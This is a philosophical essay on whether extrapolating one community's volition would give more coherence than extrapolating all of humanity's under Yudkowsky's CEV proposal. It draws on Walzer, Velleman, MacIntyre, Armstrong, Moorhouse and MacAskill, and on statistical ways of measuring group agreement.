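One can also defend a species-wide base by considering the least promising individual. If even a brutal dictator, once extrapolated, would want roughly what everyone else wants, it would matter little whether the AI extrapolated him, his country or all of humanity. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues for part of this in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay published no later than 19 April 2026. The essay is about Putin's extrapolated volition rather than his CEV, since coherence involves several people.

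Habryka imagines Putin with everything he wants and no need to hold on to power, free to make himself wiser and learn any fact. He expects this Putin to create a world full of flourishing people. Dictators have to crush rivals and pay off cronies to survive, so their behaviour in office is a poor guide to what they would do if they were safe. Habryka also thinks that the struggle for power selects mainly for competence, and that Putin has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty much like other people's. A vengeful ruler might torture his existing enemies, but would be unlikely to create trillions of new people to torture. In the comments, Habryka says he is at least 90% confident about Putin.

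Habryka compares Putin's extrapolated volition with an empty universe, or with what a random non-human mammal or a current language model would want if extrapolated. He also says that humans may "radically diverge" as they reflect, and that he would much rather have his own volition extrapolated than Putin's. His comparison falls well short of showing that everyone's extrapolated volition is nearly the same, because two futures can both be far better than an empty universe and still differ over religion, family and government. To show that it doesn't matter whose volition is extrapolated, Habryka would also have to show that such differences disappear.

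The best reply challenges even his more limited claim. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* imagines a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If he wants this only because he thinks God does, he might stop when he learns there is no God. But if he has come to see their suffering as part of a just world, the wish could survive his loss of faith. Habryka answers that most people prefer true beliefs to false ones. That helps with the first kind of zealot but not the second, whose wish no longer depends on a belief about God.

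Reflection may not change such a person anyway. Someone who hates an enemy enough might foresee that calm reflection would soften his hatred, and arrange his reflection so that it can't. In Yudkowsky's earlier example, Fred hoped to be free of hatred, so his volition did not include killing Steve. The AI has no such reason to discount the hatred of a man who is proud of it.

Nobody knows how many people are like this. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka posted on 6 May 2026, one commenter guesses that about 1% of people would be more sadistic than empathetic even when under no pressure. The commenter raises the guess to about 10% for whoever ends up controlling a superintelligence, because psychopaths seek power. The only historical evidence offered is an informal look at hereditary rulers who had lived fairly comfortable lives, about half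 of whom seemed to have ruled well. If the 1% guess is roughly right, extrapolating a single person is risky, but sadists would be a small minority in a species-wide base and probably in most communities too.

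## The view that communities would agree more

The case for a community base builds on the possibility that extrapolation would preserve some values from a person's upbringing. Its supporters can accept that all humans would agree on a good deal, as long as members of a community would agree on more.

### A clearer signal from a similar group

Spread and muddle might make everyone's extrapolated volition too chaotic for an AI to act on. In that case, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. This risk is a practical reason to prefer a group whose members are alike. Their goals conflict less and they have absorbed similar ideas, so even a crude extrapolation might give a clear result. Programmers may only manage a crude extrapolation at first, and each failed attempt gives someone else more time to build an AI with worse goals.

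One suggestion is to extrapolate only the volitions of living Nobel laureates in science. Most of them did not grow up together but share a profession, and extrapolation would give everyone much of what that profession gave them. Once a hunter-gatherer knows as much physics as the laureates, that knowledge no longer sets them apart. The laureates might still share a few values that other people don't, such as delight in finding out how nature works. In an extrapolation of all humanity, that delight might count for little against more common tastes.

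The argument from similarity also applies to communities, and in one way it is stronger for them. As small children, Icelanders learned a shared sense of what they owe their parents, and it isn't obvious that more knowledge would change it. The argument is weaker in another way, because nobody selects the members of a community. Iceland has people with a wide range of temperaments and political opinions, whereas the laureates were all selected by the same narrow criteria.

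A group of similar people may have less conflict between its members, but each member's volition won't necessarily have less muddle or spread. A thousand people who each can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City are alike, but that doesn't make any one person's choice easier to predict.

Similarity also has a drawback. If the AI misunderstands how an Icelandic childhood affects people, it will probably make the same mistake about nearly every Icelander, and the wrong answer will look like strong agreement. In a more varied group, its mistakes about different peoples are less likely to be the same. A small group may also fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

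Some people also argue for a narrower base because eight billion minds would be hard to study, but that is only a reason to include fewer people, such as a few thousand drawn by lottery from the whole world.

### Extrapolating each community separately

Choosing one community leaves everyone else out. A commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggests extrapolating "each community of humans" instead. The commenter calls this "Archipelago-style", which suggests many islands that each live by their own rules. The AI would look for wishes that Icelanders share and, separately, for wishes that Fred's people share, without needing to find any common to both. Another commenter replies that this division could not be undone if it turned out to be a mistake.

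The suggestion is a response to Stuart Armstrong's argument that agreement gets harder the further extrapolation goes. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may all treat their neighbours with the same kindness. The differences between their beliefs matter more when they vote or give to charity, and would matter most if each could redesign the universe. Extrapolating communities separately does little to solve this, because all three could live on the same street and speak the same language. To separate them, the AI would have to group people by belief, and people grouped this way might not share a history or institutions.

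The commenter later developed a longer version called Constrained Universal Altruism, in which the AI serves every group, however large or small. One person could belong to a family, a town, a religion and humanity. The AI devotes a share of its resources to each group and acts on whatever the group's present and extrapolated wishes have in common. Other things being equal, a group that is simpler to define gets a larger share, so Icelandic speakers would get more than an equally large group that can only be defined by listing its members.

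Disagreement returns when groups affect each other. Suppose one community wants to dam a river and another needs the water downstream. The AI would have to extrapolate the two groups together and follow the moral rules they would then want. For a problem such as climate change, the combined group could include nearly everyone. Separate extrapolation therefore helps most with matters that concern only one community, such as its holidays. It helps less with the treatment of children if outsiders care what happens to them.

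Sołoducha (2022), in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*, proposes a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition" for machines such as self-driving cars. He regards CEV as a form of virtue ethics that Yudkowsky tried to extend to all of humanity, although he thinks virtue ethics normally depends on the practices of a particular community. His own version returns to smaller groups and relies on the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, whose results were used to group countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

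Sołoducha takes "extrapolation" in its statistical sense of generalising from survey answers to a larger population. His proposal therefore concerns what people want now, rather than what they would want if they learned more or thought for longer. His clusters are also much larger than communities, since each covers many countries with different languages and laws. The researchers formed these clusters by grouping countries with similar answers, so the similarity within a cluster partly reflects the grouping method.

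His paper does identify a problem for any community base, which is deciding whose rules apply when people move. When a driver takes a self-driving car abroad, it could follow the preferences of the driver's cluster or those of the local people. Sołoducha asked 34 students which it should follow, and they split almost evenly. When he asked how local a car's rules should be, 47% chose the country, more than chose the city, the province or the continent. He says the survey was not meant to be representative. CEV would face the same problem with an Icelander who has lived in Hamburg for thirty years, because it may not be obvious which community's extrapolation should include her.

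### Shared starting values

There are three main reasons to expect members of a community to agree more even after extrapolation. They may start with similar values, understand their choices in the same terms, and accept the same ways of ending a dispute. Work on morality and community by Michael Walzer, Alasdair MacIntyre and David Velleman supplies premises for the first two reasons, though they were not writing about CEV.

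Walzer, a political philosopher, begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of a 1989 march in Prague. Some marchers carried signs that read "Truth" or "Justice", and Walzer knew at once what they meant. They wanted leaders who did not lie to them and police who did not arrest people arbitrarily. Almost anyone could have joined them. He calls the morality that people share across borders thin. In later arguments about health care or schools, the same Czechs would draw on their own history and on ideas that outsiders only partly shared. Walzer calls this full, local morality thick, and he thinks it comes first. People grow up with it and find out on special occasions that part of it overlaps with other people's.

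Walzer supplies the premise that people's detailed values are local. Thin morality might be enough for an AI to prevent tyranny, but it would not give the AI much guidance on how to run a school. If thick values survive extrapolation, a community would agree on more questions like that than humanity would. But Walzer describes the moralities people have now, and some of their detail may rest on mistakes that extrapolation would correct.

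Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, gives a reason to think that differences between communities could survive careful thought. His argument starts from people's need to understand one another quickly. Greta can tell whether a colleague is joking partly because both know what people in Hamburg usually take seriously. She can tell when he is offended because both know what usually gives offence there. People who want to get along therefore have to care about roughly the same things as those around them. They can differ on some things, especially private hobbies such as collecting bottle caps, but not on everything.

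According to Velleman, these shared attitudes determine what counts as a reason. In a community that admires wealth, someone's wealth is a reason to admire them. A critic can argue that people there admire the wrong sort of person, but will persuade them only by appealing to something else they already value. So when a community changes its ways for good reasons, the result depends on what it valued at the start. Two communities could both reason well and still arrive at different ways of life. This resembles the Humean view that reasoning starts from desires people already have, except that here it starts from attitudes a community shares.

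Velleman thinks there are limits to how much communities can differ. Human nature gives everyone an aversion to pain and an interest in company. The need to coordinate also favours arrangements that benefit everyone involved. For example, if two people in a boat each pull one oar and one slacks off, the boat just goes in circles. He therefore expects the moralities of all communities to share the same themes, with variations, which fits well with Walzer's thin morality.

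This account is hard to apply to extrapolated people. Velleman says people need shared attitudes because they have to interpret each other on the spot. People who thought much faster and knew much more could understand an unusual neighbour with little effort, so they would have less need to be ordinary. Extrapolation might therefore weaken the pressure that made the community's members alike. They could keep the attitudes they had already absorbed, but if those attitudes began to diverge, nothing would bring them back together.

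Velleman also allows that if everyone had to deal with everyone else, a single way of life might spread across the world. An extrapolation in which all humanity grew up farther together would create that situation, although which way of life spread would still depend on where humanity started.

Kauppinen (2015), in a review also titled *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, doubts that people justify their attitudes by showing that those attitudes are ordinary. Pointing out that the police usually arrest black people brutally does not defend the practice. Velleman can answer that the critic is appealing to another of the community's values. But Kauppinen thinks people often offer reasons that they hope would convince any reasonable person, including outsiders. For example, someone who admires Hannah Arendt's insight into politics thinks that anyone ought to admire it. If people would keep reasoning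 this way, extrapolation could lead them beyond their own community's values.

Shared starting values do not prevent a community from splitting either. In 1843 more than a third of the ministers of the Church of Scotland left to found the Free Church, an event known as the Disruption. They had the same confession of faith as the ministers who stayed, and had trained at the same universities and sat in the same assemblies. The two sides disagreed about patronage, the right of landowners and other patrons to choose a parish's minister. In 1834 the church's general assembly had given the male heads of families in a parish a veto over the patron's choice, but by 1839 the civil courts had ruled that it had no power to do so.

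Both sides believed that Christ was the head of the church, but they disagreed about what followed from this. Those who left thought that obeying the courts meant letting the state govern spiritual matters, while many who stayed thought that a church established by law had to obey the law. The ministers who left felt strongly enough to give up their salaries and houses, and such strong feelings made the disagreement worse for coherence. An AI that extrapolated the volitions of Scotland alone would have met determined opposition whichever side it favoured.

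It is hard to tell whether longer thought would have ended the quarrel. Most of the divided church reunited in 1929, though a small Free Church still exists. The two sides may have come to think more alike, but Parliament had also removed much of what they were arguing about by abolishing patronage in 1874 and recognising the church's independence in spiritual matters in 1921.

Ministers on both sides of the Disruption probably agreed with each other about far more than either side did with a Buddhist monk in Burma. This is a better reply to the example than saying the two sides had been separate communities all along, which defines a community as whoever happens to agree. The schism still shows that a community can be deeply divided on a question its members care about intensely.

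### Shared concepts and language

To agree on an answer, people have to understand the question the same way. Velleman argues that cultures divide up actions differently, so that people in one culture can do things that people in another cannot. His example, which Kauppinen discusses, is that Russian has two words where English has "lying". *Lozh* is an outright lie, while *vranyo* is an untrue story that the speaker does not expect anyone to believe, although listeners are supposed to pretend to. A glowing official report on the latest five-year plan might be *vranyo*. English has no exact equivalent, so if Velleman is right, English speakers can't agree or disagree with Russians about whether *vranyo* is wrong until they learn the concept. People who share a language don't have this problem, so an AI can compare their wishes more easily.

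In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that standards of reasoning also belong to traditions, and that there is no neutral standard by which to judge rival accounts of justice. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Hume disagree about what justice requires and about what counts as a good argument for it. This would be a serious problem for a species-wide base, because Arbital's version of extrapolation has people consider all the arguments, and people with different standards could find different ones convincing. Members of a single tradition would be more likely to judge the arguments alike.

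However, MacIntyre thinks people can leave the tradition they start with. Members of a tradition may run into problems that they cannot solve by its standards, and may find in a rival tradition both a solution and an explanation of why their own failed. They then have a good reason to change their minds. Extrapolated people would have time to learn a rival tradition from the inside, so such changes might be more common among them than among people now. It is unclear whether this would bring humanity closer to agreement, since people could leave the same tradition for different rivals.

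If people need the same concepts in order to disagree, then sharing concepts also gives them more to disagree about and makes sharper disagreements possible. Two Russians can argue over whether an official's report was *vranyo* or *lozh*, or whether a listener who played along was polite or cowardly, while an English visitor might have no opinion. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre himself describes a living tradition as a "historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. The Scottish ministers all understood what it meant for Christ to be the head of the church, so neither side could blame the quarrel on a misunderstanding.

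Coherence falls when people actively disagree, but people who have never thought about a question neither support nor oppose a wish about it. A community may therefore contain both more agreement and more opposition on the subjects it has special words for. An extrapolation of all humanity would also give outsiders the concepts behind those words, and some of them would then take sides.

Differences in language may also matter less than Velleman suggests. Kauppinen points out that a Russian can deliberately mislead someone to gain an advantage, whatever the local word for it. People in different cultures can use that more abstract description to argue about the act. Extrapolated people could learn each other's words, too. An Icelander who knew everything the AI knew would understand the Russian word *vranyo*. Of the three possible advantages of a community, a shared language is probably the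 easiest for extrapolation to provide to everyone.

But people can understand a concept without caring about it. Someone can learn exactly what a religion means by blasphemy and still see nothing wrong with it. If extrapolated people understood each other's concepts but cared about different ones, their remaining disagreement would come from their values.

### Shared institutions for settling disputes

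People who disagree may still want to settle the matter in the same way. Two Icelanders might disagree about fishing quotas but both want parliament to decide, and that agreement on procedure could be enough for an AI to act on. Fred and Greta have no parliament or court that both accept, so the AI would have to find or invent a procedure for them.

A community's institutions might also give extrapolation a better starting point. Armstrong suggests in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that the AI should first combine people's present wishes into a coherent volition and only then extrapolate it. A community has already partly combined its members' wishes through its laws, which are compromises between people who wanted different things. Many of these laws have lasted through changes of government. Humanity as a whole has treaties and some international law, but they cover much less of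 life.

However, a law that everyone obeys may have few supporters. One commenter in the same discussion says that social reality provides "convergence for cheap". Another replies that social life quickly makes people behave alike, because others can easily enforce conformity, whereas values converge more slowly and with less control. Velleman similarly notes that people may follow a convention whatever they think or feel about it, and others will understand that they are simply conforming. A driver who obeys a speed limit she considers absurd behaves like one who supports it. An AI that extrapolated both drivers might find that only one of them wants the limit.

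The history of the Free Church shows that a court ruling may do little to change people's minds. The civil courts settled the law on patronage in the 1830s, but many of the ministers who had lost left the church rather than accept the result. In 1900 most of the Free Church joined with another church. A small minority refused and claimed all of the Free Church's property, which the House of Lords awarded to them in 1904. Parliament had to pass a law the following year to divide the property between the two sides, who still disagreed about religion.

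A shared wish to let parliament or a court decide might survive extrapolation, depending on why people have it. Some people value deciding things together and would still want a vote even if they knew they would lose. Others accept a vote because they are unsure who is right. If the two Icelanders leave quotas to parliament because nobody knows how many cod there are, an AI that could count the cod would remove that reason. They might then find they disagree about whether coastal villages or the owners of large boats should get the profits, and each might prefer getting their own way to leaving the decision to parliament.

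Over a long period, institutions can change values as well as behaviour. Children who grow up under a rule often come to think it fair, so the next generation starts with more in common. This could give a community an advantage in an extrapolation that covers many years. The AI could model Fred and Greta living under a new court for decades, but neither would have any history with it at the start. If it ruled against Fred's cousin, Fred might see no reason to obey a court he had never heard of before.

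## The view that disagreement persists in groups of any size

Some critics of CEV expect that neither humanity nor any community within it would agree on much after extrapolation. They think that people who learned more and reasoned better would still want different things, and that neighbours would differ much as strangers do. If they are right, extrapolating the volitions of a community instead of all humanity gains little, because no choice of members would produce much coherence.

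### Good neighbours with different paradises

In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, posted on LessWrong on 22 September 2014, Stuart Armstrong argues that agreement gets harder as extrapolation goes further, because people think in two modes. They use near mode for concrete situations close at hand, such as a neighbour who needs a lift, and far mode for distant or abstract ones, such as the ideal society. In near mode, practical trouble and other people's reactions keep everyone's behaviour fairly similar. Far-mode ideals meet no such resistance and hardly change. In Armstrong's example, a fundamentalist Christian and a Marxist can therefore be equally kind neighbours, although each one's paradise would probably be hell for the other, and quite possibly for the person who imagined it.

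An AI with the power to redesign the world would face mostly far-mode questions. The clause "more the people we wished we were" also draws on people's ideals, so Armstrong expects far-mode thinking to dominate it.

The argument applies inside a community too. Suppose three neighbours share a staircase in Hamburg. They take in each other's parcels and agree about who sweeps the stairs. But one hopes that in a thousand years everyone will have become Christian, another wants trillions of minds running on computers in permanent bliss, and the third wants a few million people living among restored forests. They share a history, a language and a city government, but they have never had to settle this disagreement because nobody in Hamburg could act on an answer. Much of a community's apparent unity is agreement about everyday matters like stairs and parcels, whereas an AI that extrapolated far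 enough would be dealing with questions about the long-term future.

A community might still keep some of its advantage. Hamburg's residents probably have a narrower range of ideals than humanity does, so agreement could fall in both groups and still be higher in Hamburg. Extrapolation would also correct any factual mistakes behind an ideology, such as any a Marxist makes about how capitalism will end. One commenter in the thread mocks this hope by pretending to believe that people who reject the commenter's ideology had abusive childhoods or haven't learned the necessary maths, and that CEV will of course cure them. Every ideologue can say the same, so the hope doesn't help predict where they would all end up.

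Armstrong's characters are also stereotypes, as he admits. The political scientist Philip Converse, who studied American voters in the 1950s, found that only a few per cent clearly organised their political opinions around an ideology. Most people may have no detailed vision of paradise for extrapolation to preserve. Their wishes for the far future might be compatible, or too vague for anyone to tell.

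Someone replying in the same thread denies that extrapolation has to work on far-mode ideals. The writer is almost certainly Yudkowsky, because when asked whether this had always been the plan for CEV, he answers that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time. On his account, the AI would model a fundamentalist anticipating the same results from each action as the AI does, and look at what he then prefers. It wouldn't tell him that God does not exist and model him screaming that the AI is wrong. Far-mode thinking would mostly disappear, except where it applied to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios".

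The reply is strongest where an ideal would disappoint the person who holds it. Greta's neighbour might give up his forest world once he fully anticipated a toothache with no dentist. The reply is weaker for features of a future that no inhabitant would notice. Life might feel the same to everyone whether the universe held a billion people or a trillion, yet people disagree about which would be better. The Christian might also correctly anticipate a world without worship, realize he would enjoy it, and still think it wrong.

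Someone must also decide how far to trust people's reactions in a concrete situation. A heroin addict placed in one may take the heroin, although he says he wants to be rid of the craving. The reply's writer says he is unsure how to balance what people say against their urges. Another commenter would remove the craving if the addict's past self would have wanted it gone, or if the addict would be glad to have lost it once it was gone. The second test may remove too much, since people who lose their religious faith are often glad about that too.

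### Designing for lasting disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, give up the search for agreement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they write in their own name. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would converge on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry, such as that of a sphere. They suspect that people working on AI safety can likewise drop the axiom of convergence, and they explore what follows if disagreement lasts indefinitely.

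They give several reasons for doubting the axiom. Some disagreements seem to persist however much education, information and time people get. Standards of good argument vary between societies and between subgroups within them, so people may not agree on what would settle a dispute. People also learn most rules without learning why they work, and they are punished the same way for breaking a pointless rule as for breaking one that cooperation depends on. Members of a community therefore can't easily tell which of their rules other people would have reason to accept.

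These reasons count more against agreement among people as they are now than against agreement among extrapolated people. If Greta knew everything the AI knew, she would know which of Hamburg's rules were pointless. We don't know what a thousand years of education or time would do, because nobody has had that much of either. The point about standards of argument holds up better for extrapolated people, because a person needs some standard before she can judge whether another is an improvement.

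The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge patchwork quilt rather than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. Leibo and colleagues think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, as stitches hold a quilt, while people go on disagreeing. They want AI systems to behave appropriately, which means following the norms of their setting. Their "appropriateness framework" would give the systems information about that setting, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, keep the systems learning from approval and disapproval, and divide authority over the systems among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

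The second of these principles, "community customization", concerns the rules a community has now. This makes it different from a community base, and the paper never claims that a community's members would agree after reflection. One of its examples of a group with its own norms is a trade union that enforces discipline during a strike. An AI system that serves the union ought to know that members don't cross the picket line. Some of the strikers may think the strike is a mistake and stay out only because they fear being shunned. If an AI extrapolated the members' volitions, it might find them evenly split, but the union would still have a clear norm for it to follow. Customization can therefore work in a community with very little coherence. It also needs limits from outside, since a community's norms often affect other people, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex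 wedding.

Leibo and colleagues name CEV as an example of thinking that rests on the axiom. Michael Smith's theory of reasons fits this description better, because Smith does expect fully rational agents to share some desires, whatever desires they start with. Yudkowsky extrapolates only humans, and he doesn't assume they will converge, since he has the AI stop or ask a programmer if they turn out to want nothing coherent. Leibo and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that careful versions of CEV allow for immense uncertainty and treat it as a reason for caution.

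A better objection is that CEV gives people's idealized wishes authority over their present ones and treats much of today's disagreement as error to filter out. This objection holds even if the idealized wishes disagree. A striker may reasonably ask why what he would want after a century of thought should count against what he wants this week. CEV also needs some coherence among idealized wishes to be useful, though not to be defined. Without any, an AI following CEV would do nothing, while an AI built on the appropriateness framework could still help the union run its meetings.

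Even a little coherence would be useful, though, because in the 2004 proposal the AI needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The authors accept that norms against extreme acts such as war crimes are widely held, although they regard them as human constructions that people defend for practical reasons. CEV needs people to want such a norm after extrapolation, regardless of whether they discovered or invented it.

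### One person with several volitions

Disagreement could also begin inside a single person. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, raised this possibility in a review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI. Everyone's values contain some surface contradictions, but Häggström asks whether they might also contain one so deep that nobody could remove it without giving up something central.

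His candidate concerns striving. Most people would reject a future in which everyone lies in bed with electrodes in the pleasure centres of the brain, because nobody there would have anything left to strive for. So they want a future that still lacks something. But if the missing thing is worth striving for, a second future that includes it must be better, and a third that supplies whatever the second lacked must be better still. If the series ends with the beds and electrodes, which most people have already rejected, no future is good enough. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* makes a similar joke about people who love to help others, and whose ideal world would therefore need people who suffer.

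Häggström doesn't know how serious the problem is and allows that there may be a gentle way around it. One possibility is that achievements create new aims. A pianist who has mastered one sonata wants to learn another, and she may prefer a life of learning sonatas to any state in which she has finished. The series of better futures then need not end. Häggström's broader worry doesn't depend on the example, since human values could contain some other contradiction. Everybody would share that contradiction, so a community base would contain as much muddle per person as a species-wide one.

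A person's values could also be consistent and still have no single extrapolation. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has proposed alternatives to CEV, thinks one person may have many possible extrapolations. Greta's mood when she first hears an argument may affect whether she trusts it and, in turn, which arguments she trusts later. There is also no standard way to make a human more intelligent. An AI could improve her memory first, or her patience, or her ability to imagine other people's feelings, and each might produce a different Greta. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral anti-realism, calls values under-defined when nothing about the person settles which result would be right.

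In the discussion of *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, one commenter proposes asking whether you would still want a thing if it no longer made you feel good. Most people would stop watching films they didn't enjoy, but parents look after their children even when it is miserable. The commenter suspects that people who enjoy dominating others only want the feeling, which an AI could supply harmlessly. Another replies that you can redescribe almost any wish as a wish for the enjoyment of fulfilling it, and that this reasoning leads back to stimulating pleasure with electrodes. Suppose Greta loves her allotment. She may want to grow real beans, or she may want the calm that growing them brings. She never has to choose between the two in ordinary life, so there may be no answer for an AI to find.

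Yudkowsky accepts that even one person's extrapolated volition may be incoherent. He says the word "coherent" in CEV means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolation, even when it extrapolates a single human. If the extrapolation could have several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them. For example, it could let Greta keep her allotment without deciding why she values it.

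Critics reply that the coherent parts of a person's preferences may amount to almost nothing. That seems too strong for wishes that need little extrapolation. Even someone who doubts that they have coherent preferences would object if a stranger emptied their bank account. The doubt is more serious for wishes extrapolated a long way, because small accidents have had more time to add up.

This bears directly on community bases, whose supporters rely on the members being alike. Imagine a community of a thousand exact copies of Greta, who could hardly be more alike. On some question, each copy has a 70% chance of ending up in favour and a 30% chance of ending up against, depending on accidents that differ from copy to copy. The chance that two copies agree is

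0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

With ten separate questions of this kind, the chance that two copies agree on all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about one in 230. If Greta's volition is indefinite on these questions, filling a community with people like her won't produce agreement on them.

The result changes if the copies talk to each other during the extrapolation. One copy might persuade the others, and all thousand could end up in favour. But if a different copy had spoken first, they might all have ended up against. The AI should still leave the question open, as with the people who might unanimously choose either of two constitutions.

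### Whether reflection leads to one place

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions, and they put more hope in trade between people who still disagree.

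People today widely agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any purpose. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer can both support a hospital. But with the technology to pursue their aims fully, the first might turn lives into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would regard as a disaster.

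Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until the United States government pushed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This case should also worry supporters of a community base, because the Mormons were a close community with their own institutions, yet their later agreement on marriage owes a good deal to outsiders' power. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest that the spread of liberal values in recent centuries may have depended on which countries industrialised first or won the major wars, and that with a different history people might have converged on something more authoritarian.

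They then ask what would follow if moral realism were true, so that some moral claims were correct whatever anyone thought of them. People might well come to share the correct beliefs, but most would probably find those beliefs alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, many would prefer not to find out what morality demands. If they don't, people could learn the truth and carry on as before. In most cases, CEV would overcome the reluctance to find out, because the AI works out what people would want with the knowledge, whether or not they would have looked for it. But if moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, two people could agree completely about what is right and still want different things, and CEV acts on what people would want.

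If moral realism is false, nothing outside people's own attitudes makes one view correct. A person could still defer to what an idealized version of herself would prefer, but Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why different people's idealized selves should agree. When reflecting, each person has to decide how much weight to give her intuitions or a theory's simplicity, and how far she is willing to move from her present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such choices free parameters, after the adjustable quantities in a mathematical model.

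The theories that people reach also contain free parameters. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total pleasure minus suffering. They still have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones no human has ever had, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the two utilitarians' chance of agreeing to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

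They need this much precision because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. CEV doesn't need it. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best experience can both forbid an AI from turning everyone into paperclips, and both might be content with a future that neither considers the best. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to using CEV to choose one ideal future. It also suggests that a community would have little advantage in making that choice, since nothing in an Icelandic upbringing settles which computations feel best.

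A common upbringing might settle some of the choices about how to reflect. But Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, a path in which chance sets the direction of each step. Two walkers who start from the same spot and each go 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

A simple version of this model shows what could happen to a community's advantage. Represent people's views as points, and let each person take *n* steps of length 1 in random directions. If two people start a distance *d* apart and their steps are independent, their typical distance afterwards is

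√(*d*² + 2*n*)

Here "typical" means the square root of the average squared distance. Suppose two Icelanders start 2 units apart, while an Icelander and a stranger start 20 apart.

| Steps taken by each person | Two Icelanders | An Icelander and a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 14 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 143 |

The Icelanders begin ten times closer to each other than to the stranger, but after 10,000 steps the difference has almost vanished. Extrapolating from a community rather than from all of humanity would then help if the extrapolation were short, but would be nearly useless if it were long.

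The table assumes that Icelanders respond to arguments as differently from each other as from strangers. If they grew up with the same sense of what makes an argument convincing, their steps would tend to go the same way. With a correlation of 0.5 between their steps, the 2*n* in the formula becomes *n*, and two Icelanders end up about 100 units apart after 10,000 steps, compared with 143 for the Icelander and the stranger. In this model, a community's lasting advantage comes almost entirely from similar habits of reflection rather than similar starting values. Even so, its members end up much farther apart than they started. They would stay close only if something kept pulling them together, such as facts everyone has to accept or a need to go on living with each other.

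## How to measure agreement in a group and across groups

In the random-walk model, agreement meant closeness between two people's views. Other measures can rank the same groups differently. Conway and Schaller (1998), in *Methods for the Measurement of Consensual Beliefs Within Groups*, distinguish between whether a group has a consensus, a yes-or-no question that requires a threshold, and how much consensus it has. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence sets no threshold, so anyone comparing Iceland with humanity has to either choose one or measure the degree of agreement.

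### Unanimity favours small groups

The strictest threshold is unanimity. If every human would want not to be turned into paperclips, then every Icelander would too. Removing people from an extrapolation base therefore never loses a unanimous wish, and it may add some, because the people removed may include everyone who objected. By this measure, the best base is a single person, since nobody else is there to disagree. The argument assumes, like Arbital's version of extrapolation, that changing the base doesn't change what each person would want.

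Unanimity also becomes rare quickly as a group grows. Suppose each person independently has a 99% chance of favouring some wish. The chance that everyone favours it is 98% for two people, 37% for a hundred, and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. A community could easily score higher than humanity on this measure just because it is smaller, even if its members were no more alike than people in general.

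### A random group of the same size

A fairer test is to compare a community with a group of the same size drawn at random from humanity, because larger groups are less likely to be unanimous. Suppose 95% of Icelanders and 80% of humanity would favour a wish. Ten randomly chosen Icelanders would all favour it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for ten people chosen at random from the whole world. Two people chosen from the whole world would both favour it 64% of the time, which is more often than the ten Icelanders, but only because there are fewer of them.

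Researchers who study teams already use this kind of test. Bliese's *rgr.agree*, a routine for the statistical language R, forms random pseudo-groups the same sizes as the actual groups. It then compares the variance of people's answers (the average squared difference from their group's mean) in the actual groups and the pseudo-groups. *Central tendency and matched difference approaches for assessing interrater agreement* (2018) uses the difference between actual and random groups to separate real agreement from "pseudo agreement".

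Keeping the groups the same size also avoids a statistical error that Conway and Schaller describe. If two people answer 2 on a scale and two answer 4, the variance is 1. Most software defaults to a formula meant for samples from a larger population, which gives 1.33. For eight people split the same way, that formula gives 1.14, so the larger group wrongly appears to agree more.

A community that passes the test may agree for reasons other than a shared history. Icelanders, for example, are richer and older than the average human. If a random group with the same ages and incomes agreed just as much, Iceland's history, language and institutions would explain little of that agreement. Icelanders might also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would bring their answers close together even if their wishes differed. Random groups from the whole world would not share this habit to the same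 degree, so the test would count it as agreement.

### Two communities and ten communities

Percentages are easier to interpret than variances, but a low percentage can be ambiguous. Conway and Schaller point out that if only 10% of people think taxes are too high, there may be strong agreement that they are not. One solution is to use the percentage of people on the larger side.

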